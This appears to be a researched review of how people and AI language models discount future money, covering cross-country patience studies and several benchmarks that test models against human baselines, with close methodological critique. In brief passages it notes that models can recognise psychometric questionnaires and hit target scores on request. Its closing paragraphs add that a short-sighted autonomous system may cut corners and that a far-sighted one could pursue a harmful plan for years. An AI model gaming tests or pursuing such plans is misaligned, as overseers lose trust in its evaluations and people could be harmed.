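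The main objection is that a country's wealth could make its people patient, rather than the other way around. In a rich country with stable prices and reliable banks, waiting is easier and safer. The researchers reply in part with an economic model in which patient people save and study more, which also raises other people's productivity. The model can reproduce the finding that patience and income are much more strongly related across countries than across individuals.

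Noise in the survey would produce some of the same pattern, because it roughly halves the apparent effect of individual patience but mostly cancels out in national averages. A model that fits the data shows that patience could make countries richer, but it doesn't rule out that wealth also makes people more patient.

### Why correlations between countries are weak evidence

These studies compare some 60 to 100 countries, but neighbouring countries are not independent cases. Much of South America, for example, shares a language family, a religion, a colonial past and a history of high inflation. Counting each country separately therefore overstates the amount of independent evidence.

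Correcting for this problem can make a significant result non-significant. In Burro and colleagues' 2020 analysis, the correlation between patience and speaking a language that doesn't require future marking is 0.27. With 61 independent countries, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.035). If the countries carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the probability is about 25 per cent.

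Researchers can also choose from many national characteristics. If someone tests 20 unrelated ones at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to predict patience. The characteristics that do correlate with patience also tend to correlate with one another. In the same analysis, patience rises with GDP per head, life expectancy, the availability of credit and distance from the equator. With so few countries, it's hard to tell which of these matters.

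Adjusting for GDP does not settle whether language affects patience. If wealth makes people more patient, a researcher studying language has to remove the effect of wealth. But if language makes people more patient and patience makes them wealthier, removing the effect of wealth also removes part of the effect of language. The right adjustment therefore depends on the causes the researcher is trying to discover.

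A true relation between countries need not hold among the people within them. Suppose everyone in a rich country with 2 per cent inflation and a poor country with 50 per cent inflation wants a real return of 5 per cent. To wait a year, people in the rich country want 7 per cent more money and people in the poor country want 57.5 per cent more. In this example, national income predicts discounting perfectly, but a person's income does not predict it within either country. Similarly, Ruggeri and colleagues found a relation between inequality and discounting across countries, but none between discounting and a person's own income relative to the national median.

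A pattern across countries can even reverse within them. Countries where people live longer, which usually have older populations, score as more patient in Burro and colleagues' data, but within countries, older people are on average less willing to wait. Someone who used the national pattern to predict individual choices would expect a 70-year-old to be more patient than a 25-year-old neighbour, and would be wrong more often than right.

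## Tests of AI models against human discounting data

Researchers have put many of the same kinds of questions to AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's answers show what it might choose on someone's behalf and how well it could stand in for people in a survey. They don't reflect financial need, because a model has no living expenses and never receives the money. Most comparisons with humans rely on figures or findings from earlier research, and the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers use.

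### The 61-country questions as a benchmark

An early test, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), gave 35 language models the questions from the 61-country survey, along with six other experiments from cognitive psychology. The models included GPT-4, Claude-1, Claude-2 and several versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, all now obsolete. Each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and then offered a new one, such as $500 now or $550 in 12 months, and the model completed the sentence "I prefer option".

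The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. A model would then give the same answers every time, so they ran the discounting questions only once per model. They scored the answers from 0 to 19, as in the survey, then rescaled the scores so that 0 represented random choices and 1 the average human.

Google's text-bison and Meta's LLaMA-2-70 looked short-sighted. Claude, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and LLaMA-2-70-chat looked far-sighted, and GPT-4 looked much like a human. LLaMA-2-70-chat is LLaMA-2-70 with further training for conversation, which probably explains why the two differ.

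Coda-Forno and colleagues do not say whose answers set the human average for this task. The 61-country sample is the obvious candidate, but its mean of 10.3 is a poor reference point because random answers would score 9.5 on average. If those were the two anchors, random and human scores would be only 0.8 points apart. Each point on the questionnaire would then move a model by 1.25 on the rescaled measure, and a model that scored 0 out of 19 would get about −12. GPT-4's score would be close to the human average, but it would also be close to chance.

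Using a national average could give a very different result. A model that scored 10 would look impatient compared with Japan's average of 7.1 and patient compared with Argentina's 14.1. Using Japan as the anchor would also reverse the direction of the scale, because Japanese respondents scored below chance.

The example prompts in the appendix also suggest that the benchmark may have adjusted its offers in the opposite direction from the survey. In the survey, people who chose to wait for $550 were next offered a smaller later sum, and people who took the $500 were offered a larger one. In one of the benchmark's examples, a model that has chosen to wait for $550 is next offered $600 for waiting. In another, a model that has taken $5,000 over a later $5,500 is offered $5,100 for waiting, and then $5,050. If the benchmark ran like its examples, a consistent model would keep repeating its first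 answer and could score only 0 or 5 on each set of gains.

The scoring of payments is also unclear. According to the appendix, a model that always chooses the sooner option gets all 19 points, but in the survey, people got no points for paying their bills sooner. These may be errors in the description rather than the test, but anyone reusing the benchmark should check its code first.

### The shape of a model's discount curve

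In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the shape of models' discount curves. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated a model's indifference point, the later sum at which it would be equally likely to choose either option.

The researchers then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's indifference points. Delays of up to five years are long enough to tell the two curves apart.

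The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o lay close to the hyperbolic curve and far from the exponential one. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential fit. This trend is probably not just a result of more capable models giving less erratic answers, since that should have improved both fits. The main analysis by Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose choices produced no consistent curve, so the trend covers only models with reasonably regular answers.

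They did not give the questions to any people, but cite earlier work to say that humans also tend to discount hyperbolically. The match is loose, since the human studies do not establish that the ordinary hyperbola fits people everywhere. Every delay also started from the present, so subadditivity or trouble with the calculation could have produced the same curve in the models.

Mazeika and colleagues also infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone can't show this, because the weight also depends on k. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 2 per year values $1,000 in five years at $91, while an exponential discounter with a rate of 5 per cent per year values it at $784.

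### How the Kirby questionnaire gives a value of k

The most direct comparison of rates uses the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, from a 1999 study of heroin users by Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel. It consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay of between a week and about six months. Each question has a value of k at which a hyperbolic discounter would be indifferent. For $31 today or $85 in seven days, it is:

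k = (85/31 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.25 per day

A person's k is higher than that if they take the $31 and lower if they wait. For $54 today or $60 in 111 days, the same calculation gives 0.0010 per day, so only a fairly patient person would wait. The 27 questions cover nine levels of k, with three questions at each.

To score the answers, a researcher tries values of k between neighbouring questions and counts how many of the 27 choices each value predicts. The person's score is the value that predicts the most choices. Few people answer with perfect consistency, so the researcher also reports the share of choices that this value predicts.

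Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave this questionnaire to two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They also report results for a Claude model and a Gemini model but don't name the versions. The table compares the models' scores with those of the two groups in the 1999 study. The last column uses the hyperbolic formula.

| | k per day | k per year | Sum wanted in 30 days instead of $100 now |
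|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.58 | $105 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.91 | $108 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 4.7 | $139 |
| Heroin users | 0.025 | 9.1 | $175 |

The models' k was five to eight times lower than that of the human controls. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a range of three to eight, but the three comes from Qwen3-4B when they told it to answer as a heroin user.

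### Three identical scores and one control group

It looks striking that three different models had exactly the same k, but the questionnaire makes such coincidences likely. Its questions jump from a k of 0.0010 per day to one of 0.0025, with nothing in between. Consider someone who takes $54 today over $60 in 111 days, but waits 80 days for $30 instead of taking $25 today. That person's k could be anywhere between the two levels, and the score is the geometric midpoint:

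√(0.0010 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.0016 per day

The three models could have had yearly values as different as 0.37 and 0.91 and still received the same score. About two of each model's 27 answers also did not fit. The result is good evidence that all three accepted a small premium for waiting when answering this questionnaire, but weak evidence that they discount at the same rate.

The human figure should be interpreted at least as carefully. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the controls as people who did not use drugs. Kirby, Petry and Bickel compared them with heroin users in outpatient treatment and did not set out to measure how Americans in general discount, let alone people in other countries.

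The controls also discounted steeply by the standards of other research. Vincent's average formula, which comes from 19 studies of hypothetical dollars, gives a k of about 0.0034 per day for a delayed sum of $55, roughly a quarter of the controls' k. Claude and Gemini discount about an eighth as steeply as the controls, but about half as steeply as Vincent's average. That would not be unusual for a human study, since a study one standard deviation below the average has a k about a third as large as the average. The models still look fairly patient, but the claim that they are several times more patient than humans depends mainly on the choice of control group.

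### Searching for the switching point

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested the Qwen models more closely. For each of the 27 questions, they held the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find to the nearest dollar where the model changed its choice. If the model has a stable discount rate, the k at that point should be similar to its questionnaire score.

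| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| k per day from the questionnaire | 0.0025 | 0.0016 |
| Questions with a switching point | 26 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| Median k per day at the switching points | 0.018 | 0.057 |

Qwen3-8B discounts about one-eighth as steeply as the human controls when measured by the questionnaire score, but more than four times as steeply when measured by its switching points.

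The second figure covers only eight questions. The researchers treat the lack of a switching point as a sign of extreme impatience, because a model may turn down even 20 times the immediate sum. But Qwen3-8B's score of 0.0016 implies that it chose the later sum on about two-thirds of the questions in their original form. On some of the 19 questions without a switching point, it may have chosen the later sum whatever its size.

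The models showed both kinds of behaviour when the researchers had them write out some reasoning before answering. Qwen3-4B took $31 today over $620 in a week, after naming inflation as a possible reason not to wait for a smaller sum. Qwen3-8B, in the role of a heroin user, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. Qwen3-4B also took $47 now over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later sum was $925, although it wrote almost the same reasons for taking the money now in both cases.

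Most of this did not show up in the standard score. About 93 per cent of Qwen3-8B's questionnaire answers fitted a single k, compared with 96 per cent for the human controls, a difference of about one answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack the stable preferences that people have. They may be right, but nobody tested the human controls with the search for switching points, and people might look less stable under that test.

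### Whether more money and longer delays matter

A value of k makes sense only if a chooser wants more money for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether this holds for several families of open-weight models, with and without written reasoning. The later sums ranged from $7 to $85 and the delays from one week to about six months, much like those in the Kirby questionnaire. The prompt told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the length of the wait.

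The researchers modelled the chance of choosing the later payment as:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b × delay + c × premium))

The premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the earlier one. For a sensible chooser, b is negative and c is positive, so the premium needed to make the two options equally attractive rises with the delay. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, with the required premium falling as the delay grew. A hypothetical example of this pattern is a required premium of 20 per cent for a one-month delay but only 10 per cent for six months.

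Most of the other models showed no sensible pattern either. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose choices implied a larger premium for longer waits both with and without reasoning, though the size of the premium differed between the two. In one part of the test, each delay appeared with only two premiums for each later sum, which makes the effects of delay and premium harder to separate. The other part combined every pair of sums with every pair of dates, so the test's design is unlikely to fully explain the lack of sensible patterns.

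With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and certain payments almost exactly by their average payoff, but it wanted less money for waiting longer. This is a more basic departure from human behaviour than discounting too much or too little, because no positive k can describe it. Tak and colleagues based the human side of their comparison on published findings, which leave little doubt that people usually want more money for a longer wait.

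Some models respond to the order of the options, an even more superficial feature. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts asked for the option with the greatest benefit by a deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

The Claude models, GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the $20,000 at least 95 per cent of the time. About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose the payment that would come too late. When the deadline was two years, it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order of the options. Raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

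This test measures whether a model takes account of a deadline, not its discount rate. But a preference for whichever option comes first would distort any of the other tests. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options as part of their general method, and Tak and colleagues also varied it. Nearly all of CogBench's example prompts put the sooner payment first, so a model that favoured the first option would have looked impatient about gains.

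### Telling a model who and where it is

If people in different countries discount differently, a model that stands in for them should change its answers when the country changes. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models. It used a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later payment of about 20 cents, a few weeks apart, and asked each model for the number of the question at which it would first switch to the later payment. An instruction before the list told the model, for example, to answer as a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe, as a finance minister, or as someone in a national disaster.

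No model's answers varied reliably with the place given in the instructions, but DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini responded to some other instructions. Both were more willing to wait when told to act as a finance minister and less willing when the instructions described a disaster.

The researchers also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and measured how much this changed the discount factor, the share of its value that a payment keeps over the delay. On their list, the factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so it could change by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

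The list is too coarse to show whether models can imitate national differences. Even its most patient score, 0.95 over about four weeks, corresponds to a discount rate of about 95 per cent a year. A model that discounted at 10 per cent a year as a European and at 90 per cent as an Iranian would get the same score in both roles, because in each it would wait for 20 cents instead of taking 19. Mazyaki and colleagues also set out to compare the models with a sample of people, but the findings they discuss concern differences between models and between instructions.

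Rios-Sialer and colleagues had a human result to compare against, since heroin users in the 1999 study had about twice the k of the controls. When they prompted the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user in treatment, k rose by a factor of about 1.6 in both. A few changed answers could account for that rise because the questionnaire is so coarse. When Qwen3-8B had to write out its reasoning in the same role, it chose the delayed reward on 22 of the 27 questions, and some of its reasons cited building better habits and staying in recovery. Its answers reflected how a patient ought to choose, whereas the patients in 1999 were more impatient than the controls.

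### One model, several answers

In these studies, models often look patient on short questionnaires, as Claude did in CogBench and as Claude and Gemini did on the Kirby questions. More capable models also tend to make more regular choices. Their choices fitted a hyperbolic curve better in Mazeika and colleagues' study, and the leading commercial models made far fewer mistakes than most small ones in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' deadline test. Size alone doesn't reliably predict how regular a model's choices are, since Tak and colleagues found the clearest pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), although they also tested one with 70 billion.

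The task often matters as much as the model. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later produced a smooth hyperbolic curve. On the list of eight choices about 20 cents, its answers were so inconsistent that Mazyaki and colleagues compared it to a random number generator. GPT-4o made one choice at a time in the first task, but in the second it had to work through eight choices without writing any of them down and then report a row number. The second task may therefore test the ability to keep track of choices more than patience.

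Qwen3-8B is an even clearer case, because three tests with similar sums and delays gave different results. On the Kirby questionnaire, it looked far more patient than the human controls. In the search for switching points, it looked less patient than the controls on the few questions that gave a result, and had no measurable rate on the rest. In Tak and colleagues' test, it behaved much as a person might, and required a larger premium for a longer wait. Depending on the test, a researcher could report that the model is more patient than people, less patient, or similar to them.

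All of this evidence is about models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The newest models named in the studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, took only the deadline test, so the studies report no discount rates for them.

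## What limits human discounting data as a baseline for AI

On the Kirby questionnaire, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B had a k of 0.0016 per day and the human controls had one of 0.013, which makes the models look very patient. The 61-country survey could make the same models look very impatient. It offered people $500 now or a larger sum in a year, and a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.0016 per day would want:

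500 × (1 + 0.0016 × 365) = $792

The survey's top offer was $750. A model on this curve would refuse every delayed gain up to that amount and score 5 out of 5, which is higher than the average in any of the 61 countries. On the controls' curve, the delayed gain would have to be about $2,870, so they would also score 5, and the scores would not show the eightfold difference in k.

The survey's respondents would look just as odd on the Kirby scale. By the same formula, anyone who accepted $750 or less had a k of at most 0.5 per year, or 0.0014 per day. Respondents averaged 3.6 points, so at least 28 per cent of them must have accepted $750 or less, and all of those people would count as more patient than the three models.

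These calculations extend the curve well beyond the Kirby questionnaire, whose longest delay is about six months and whose largest sum is $85. They are meant to show how poorly the curve predicts people's choices when it is extended that far. People's k usually falls as the delay or the sum grows, so a researcher can't carry it from one study to another as if it were a fixed trait, even though the formula accepts any delay and any sum. If the models' k fell with the sum as in Vincent's average formula, starting from a typical Kirby sum of $55, they would require about $660 and score 4. That slope comes from human data, and there is no particular reason to expect it in a model. Anyone who compares a model's k over a few weeks with human answers about a year is extrapolating in the same way, even without writing out the arithmetic.

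### The same questions and the same scoring

The obvious remedy is to give the model the questions that people answered and score both by the same rules, but this is easy to get wrong. Coda-Forno and colleagues took CogBench's questions from the 61-country survey, but the example prompts appear to adjust the offers in the wrong direction, and some of the wording is garbled, such as the option "Wait 12 months to receive 600 dollars now". If a model chooses the other option, we can't tell whether the choice reflects impatience or the confusing wording.

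Researchers can catch such mistakes before testing any model by writing a short program that discounts at a known rate, such as 15 per cent a year, and running it through both versions of the test. In the survey, the program would reject $550, accept $600 and score 3 points for small gains. In a version that offers $510 after $550 is rejected, it would keep rejecting the offers and score 5. The program's discount rate is the same both times, so the difference must come from the test.

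Published reports often leave out the details that such a check requires. *HumanVQA* (2026), a paper on tests of how well AI models understand images, audited 101 benchmark reports. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants and only one gave the screen resolution. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took the human test, how those people were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the model's. The same rules would suit discounting studies.

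### Which humans

Because human groups differ so much in how steeply they discount, others can check a claim that models discounted less than humans only if it specifies the human group, such as the controls in the 1999 heroin study.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put World Values Survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

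The researchers then compared the model's answers with each country's average answers. The match was weaker for countries culturally more distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries. They found a similar result with a test of thinking style, which asked which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People who think in categories pair hair with beard, while people who think in relationships pair hair with shampoo. The model's answers were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

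The model could be closer to Americans than to any other population and still differ a lot from them. Atari and colleagues also found that on some dimensions it was an outlier from every human population. The model is now several generations old, and the questions were about values and thinking style, so the study does not show that current models discount money as Americans do. But it is a good reason not to treat a match with one rich country as a match with people in general.

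A model can also treat countries differently without reflecting how patient their people are. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had five models act as an assistant to users in 193 countries. Each user had just arrived at an appointment and could get a partial refund, between $1 and $25, for waiting an hour. The researchers estimated the smallest refund each model would accept. The average was highest for users in Europe, at $12.20, and lowest for users in Africa, at $7.50.

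The national patience scores of Rieger and colleagues explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in these sums for every model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, average income explained more than 80 per cent. This does not necessarily mean the models failed to capture national patience, because the price of an hour in a waiting room should depend partly on wages. That hour uses up time a person could spend on something else, whereas someone waiting a year for $550 can still use the year for other things. Researchers describe both as time preferences, but human data on one cannot serve as a baseline for the other.

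### The spread of human answers

A model can match a population's average preference without matching anyone in it. Suppose half of a population needs 5 per cent more to wait a year and the other half needs 60 per cent more. A model with a threshold of 32.5 per cent matches the average exactly, but for any offer between $525 and $800 in place of $500 now, its choice is wrong for half the population. In the 61-country survey, individual scores spanned at least 12 of the 19 points in every country, so this problem also applies to real populations.

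CogBench runs each model once, which gives a single point to compare with a whole distribution of human results. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary, but only within that one model. Much of the variation in a human population is between people, and someone who is patient one week tends to be patient the next.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) shows how much this matters for political opinions, which simulated respondents tend to hold too uniformly within each party. Adding noise increases the variation between respondents, but mainly by making each of them answer more randomly. With Qwen models, such respondents were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as humans when asked the same questions twice. A simulated panel then showed about twice as much change of opinion as the real one. When the researchers made the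 simulated respondents answer consistently, the added variation between them disappeared.

A simulated population for discounting should therefore give answers as spread out as those of the real population, and each simulated person should answer similarly when asked again in a new conversation. For single questions about patience, the correlation between people's first and second answers is typically 0.5 to 0.6, so that range is a reasonable target for the simulation, and a correlation near 0 or near 1 would be unrealistic.

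### Currency, date and inflation

When a prompt mentions "$500" but gives no date, a model's answer depends on assumptions about what the money will buy and how fast prices are rising. People who took the 61-country survey knew the date and answered in their own currency.

The problem is worst for countries with unstable prices, where inflation alone can move a person from one end of the survey's scale to the other. A model told to answer as an Argentine could draw on text from years of stable prices or from years of very high inflation. Putting every question in dollars does not solve this, because the human answers were about pesos and people can discount two currencies differently. Poles, for example, discounted old zlotys more steeply than dollars. He and colleagues, who offered the same range of dollar refunds to users in Switzerland and Afghanistan, suggest using local currencies in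 future work.

A researcher can test how much a model's answers to an undated prompt depend on an assumed inflation rate by adding a line that states the rate and changing it from 2 to 50 per cent. If the answers change a lot, the original results depended on an unrecorded assumption. If they don't change at all, they fail to account for inflation, which ought to matter to anyone choosing between money now and money later.

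Kosfeld and colleagues' experiments would make a better human baseline than most because their conditions are clear enough to reproduce. A researcher could give a model the same 25 choices in yuan, with the same promise to adjust the later payment for inflation, and compare its answers with those of 395 students in Xiamen. The comparison would have a clear but narrow scope, since all the students attended one university.

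### Language

The 61-country survey ran in 40 languages, while researchers usually test models in English. Questioning a model in the respondents' language does not always bring its answers closer to theirs.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compares people's choices between lotteries with those of OpenAI models simulating the same people. For respondents in Nanjing and Hong Kong, the models' answers were further from the real ones in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to their everyday language. The size of this effect may be different for choices about delayed payments. But because the simulated person is the same in both languages, a difference between a model's Chinese and English answers cannot come from that person.

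The right language for testing a model depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers trying to predict how people in Nanjing will choose should use whichever language predicts better. But if they want to know how an assistant treats users in Nanjing, they should test it in Chinese, however inaccurate the answers are, because those are the answers users there will get.

### Who gets dropped

Ruggeri and colleagues dropped nearly half of the people who started their survey, which left a more consistent set of human answers. If a researcher compares that set with every answer a model gives, the model will look erratic partly because its answers weren't filtered.

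The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose choices produced no consistent curve, so their results make models look more consistent than they generally are. Mazyaki and colleagues report that some models, notably Gemini and Qwen, often declined to choose. An analysis that drops those refusals covers only the cases where the model made a choice.

Some exclusion rules, such as a limit on fast answers, make no sense for a model that always answers within seconds. Attention checks can still be used, and a suitable one would probably have caught Qwen3-8B when it chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had immediately. The simplest safeguard is to report the comparison twice, once with exclusions applied to both people and models and once without any. If the models look more patient than people in only one version, the difference depends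 on the exclusions.

### Questionnaires the model has already seen

A model's training data may include the questionnaire, the scoring rules and the published results. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested what 21 models knew about four well-known questionnaires on personality and values. When the researchers hid the key word in a question, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models could match questions to the traits they measure.

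Many models could also produce a target score on request. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 missed the target by an average of only 0.1 points per question, whereas random answers would miss by 1.7. But models were much worse at recalling the exact wording of the questionnaires than at identifying what they measured. When models reconstructed whole questions, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait would be.

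The study did not cover discounting, but there is some evidence of similar recognition in discounting tasks. Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to explain its answer to their list of choices about 20 cents. It described the list as a classic test of a person's discount rate, mentioned the economist David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting, and wrote that it had simulated a likely human response. On one occasion it had switched to the later payment at the seventh question, which implies a premium of 33 to 43 per cent for a three-week wait. On another it had switched at the fifth, which implies 18 to 25 per cent.

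A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. This explanation gave the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30 per cent, when it is 43. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B once wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait. Still, if a model recognises the test, its answers are hard to interpret. Human-like answers could come from published averages, and patient answers from advice about saving.

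CogBench is more exposed to this problem on discounting than on its other six tasks, because Coda-Forno and colleagues used fixed questions for discounting but generated new problems for the rest. Changing the amounts would provide a check. A choice between $430 now and $473 in a year offers the same 10 per cent return as one between $500 now and $550 in a year, but is much less likely to appear in print. A model that treats the two choices very differently is responding to something other than the return.

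### Wording, order and repeated runs

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran their test with large sums without a deadline. The table shows how often four models passed up $20,000 in six months for the larger payment in ten years.

| Model | $20,000 listed first | Ten-year payment listed first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
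| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Haiku mostly chose whichever option came second, so its overall figure of 62 per cent is not good evidence of a mild preference for waiting. The model would have looked extremely patient if the sooner payment had always been listed first, and impatient if the later payment had always been listed first.

Wording can matter as much as order. He and colleagues worded their appointment question in three equivalent ways. With two of the wordings, Mistral-Large-3's average refund for each continent was between $9 and $18. With the third, its refund was $25, the highest possible value, for all 193 countries. The refunds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 changed much less.

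Repeating the same prompt does not show how much a model's answers depend on its wording or order. If a model chooses to wait in 62 per cent of 1,000 runs, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points, but that margin applies only to the prompt tested. Swapping two lines of a prompt could move a result by 77 points. Researchers should vary the wording and order, and report the range of results.

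Delay-speedup asymmetry shows that people are also sensitive to wording, so a model can be sensitive to it and still resemble them. The fair test is to give people and the model the same wordings and compare how much their answers change.

### Assigned identities

Researchers usually simulate a population with one model by telling it to answer as different kinds of people. In Mazyaki and colleagues' test, naming a country did not reliably change choices about delayed money, and studies of other survey questions suggest similar problems. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found that models tended to keep the same viewpoint when the respondent's demographic details changed. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models' answers to the World Values Survey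 stayed close to Western views even when the prompt named another country, and varied much less than people's answers.

Naming a country can also change a model's answers through a stereotype. A model told that someone is Lebanese might choose money now because it has information about the collapse of the Lebanese currency, or because it associates poorer countries with impatience. Its answers to the survey could be the same in both cases. Offering the respondent dollars, or telling the model that prices are stable, would help to separate the two explanations.

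### Whose money it is

People answering hypothetical questions can at least imagine what they would do with $500, and they have bills to pay and plans for next year. The DeepSeek model wrote that it had no "use for money". It is unclear what it would mean for such a system to prefer $500 now.

A model's answer to a discounting question could be a forecast of what a typical person would choose, a recommendation to the person asking, or just a likely continuation of the text. Each reading calls for a different comparison. A forecast can be checked against what people actually choose, but a recommendation has to be judged by whether it is good for the person who receives it. Gemini and Qwen declined to choose, which may have been the most accurate response to a question about their own preferences.

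The prompt can remove much of this ambiguity by stating whose money is at stake. In He and colleagues' test, the model decides for a user who has nothing else to do that day, so both the wait and the refund are the user's. A discounting test could likewise describe a user with $2,000 in savings and no debts, and ask the model to choose for them. We would learn little about the model's own patience, but the task would be much closer to the decisions that assistants make.

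### What human data remain useful for

Incoherent choices can be identified without a human average. For example, a model that rejects $550 in a year but accepts $510 is contradicting itself. Human data help in judging how serious an inconsistency is. Many people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so a model that does this resembles them. But human studies give little reason to expect the payment a model requires to fall as the wait grows, which Tak and colleagues found with one version of Qwen3-4B.

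Even the human controls' answers to the Kirby questionnaire did not all fit a single k, so it would be unreasonable to expect a model's answers to fit perfectly. But a high rate of consistent answers is not enough, because a model that always chose to wait would fit a single k perfectly. The test also needs offers that any sensible chooser would refuse, such as $54 in 117 days instead of $54 today.

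Human data are indispensable for predicting what people will choose. A company might want to know how many customers would accept a discount for paying a year in advance, or a researcher might want to try out a questionnaire before paying for a survey. A model is useful for this only if it predicts better than simpler methods. In the 61-country survey, for example, it could be given a person's answers about sums near $500 and used to predict their answers about sums near $5,000. A simpler method would be to assume that each person is slightly more patient with the larger sums, which would probably work fairly well.

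Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, built simulated respondents from public data on people's behaviour. These rarely predicted survey answers better than basic demographic details did, largely because the data came from the wrong population. Assigning the simulated respondents accurately to the target groups improved the predictions substantially. Simulated respondents built from real survey answers also did better on new questions as the number of earlier answers grew. This suggests that a few of a person's own choices about delayed money may predict their discounting better than a long description of who they are.

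### Whether an AI should discount as people do

A model could reproduce human discounting perfectly and still make bad decisions for its users, because the right choice depends on each user's finances, not on the average American k. If an assistant is choosing between $500 now and $550 in a year, it should take the money now for a user with high-interest credit card debt, but wait for a user with no debts, no urgent expenses and savings that earn 4 per cent.

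Copying a national average could harm users. An assistant that mistook Lebanese answers given during the currency collapse for a lasting national preference might turn down a safe 50 per cent return in dollars for a user in Beirut. Copying present bias would be just as unhelpful to someone who had asked for help with saving, because they want to change their usual choices.

An assistant much more patient than its user might lock away money that the user would rather spend, and it is the user's money. This is a reason to follow that particular user's wishes rather than a population average, which may be far from them.

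He and colleagues take no position on how models should value people's time. They note that differences in wages and living costs make some variation between countries reasonable, but that putting a lower price on some people's time could seem unfair. Human data cannot settle that question because they record how people choose, not how an assistant should treat them.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe choosing the right time preference as an alignment question, a question about what an AI system ought to value. More patience is not necessarily better for systems that act on their own over long periods. A short-sighted system may cut corners and leave the consequences for later, while one that gives great weight to the distant future could be better at pursuing a harmful plan for years. We cannot determine a safe level of patience between these two from a human k, whether it is 0.013 per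 day or any other value.
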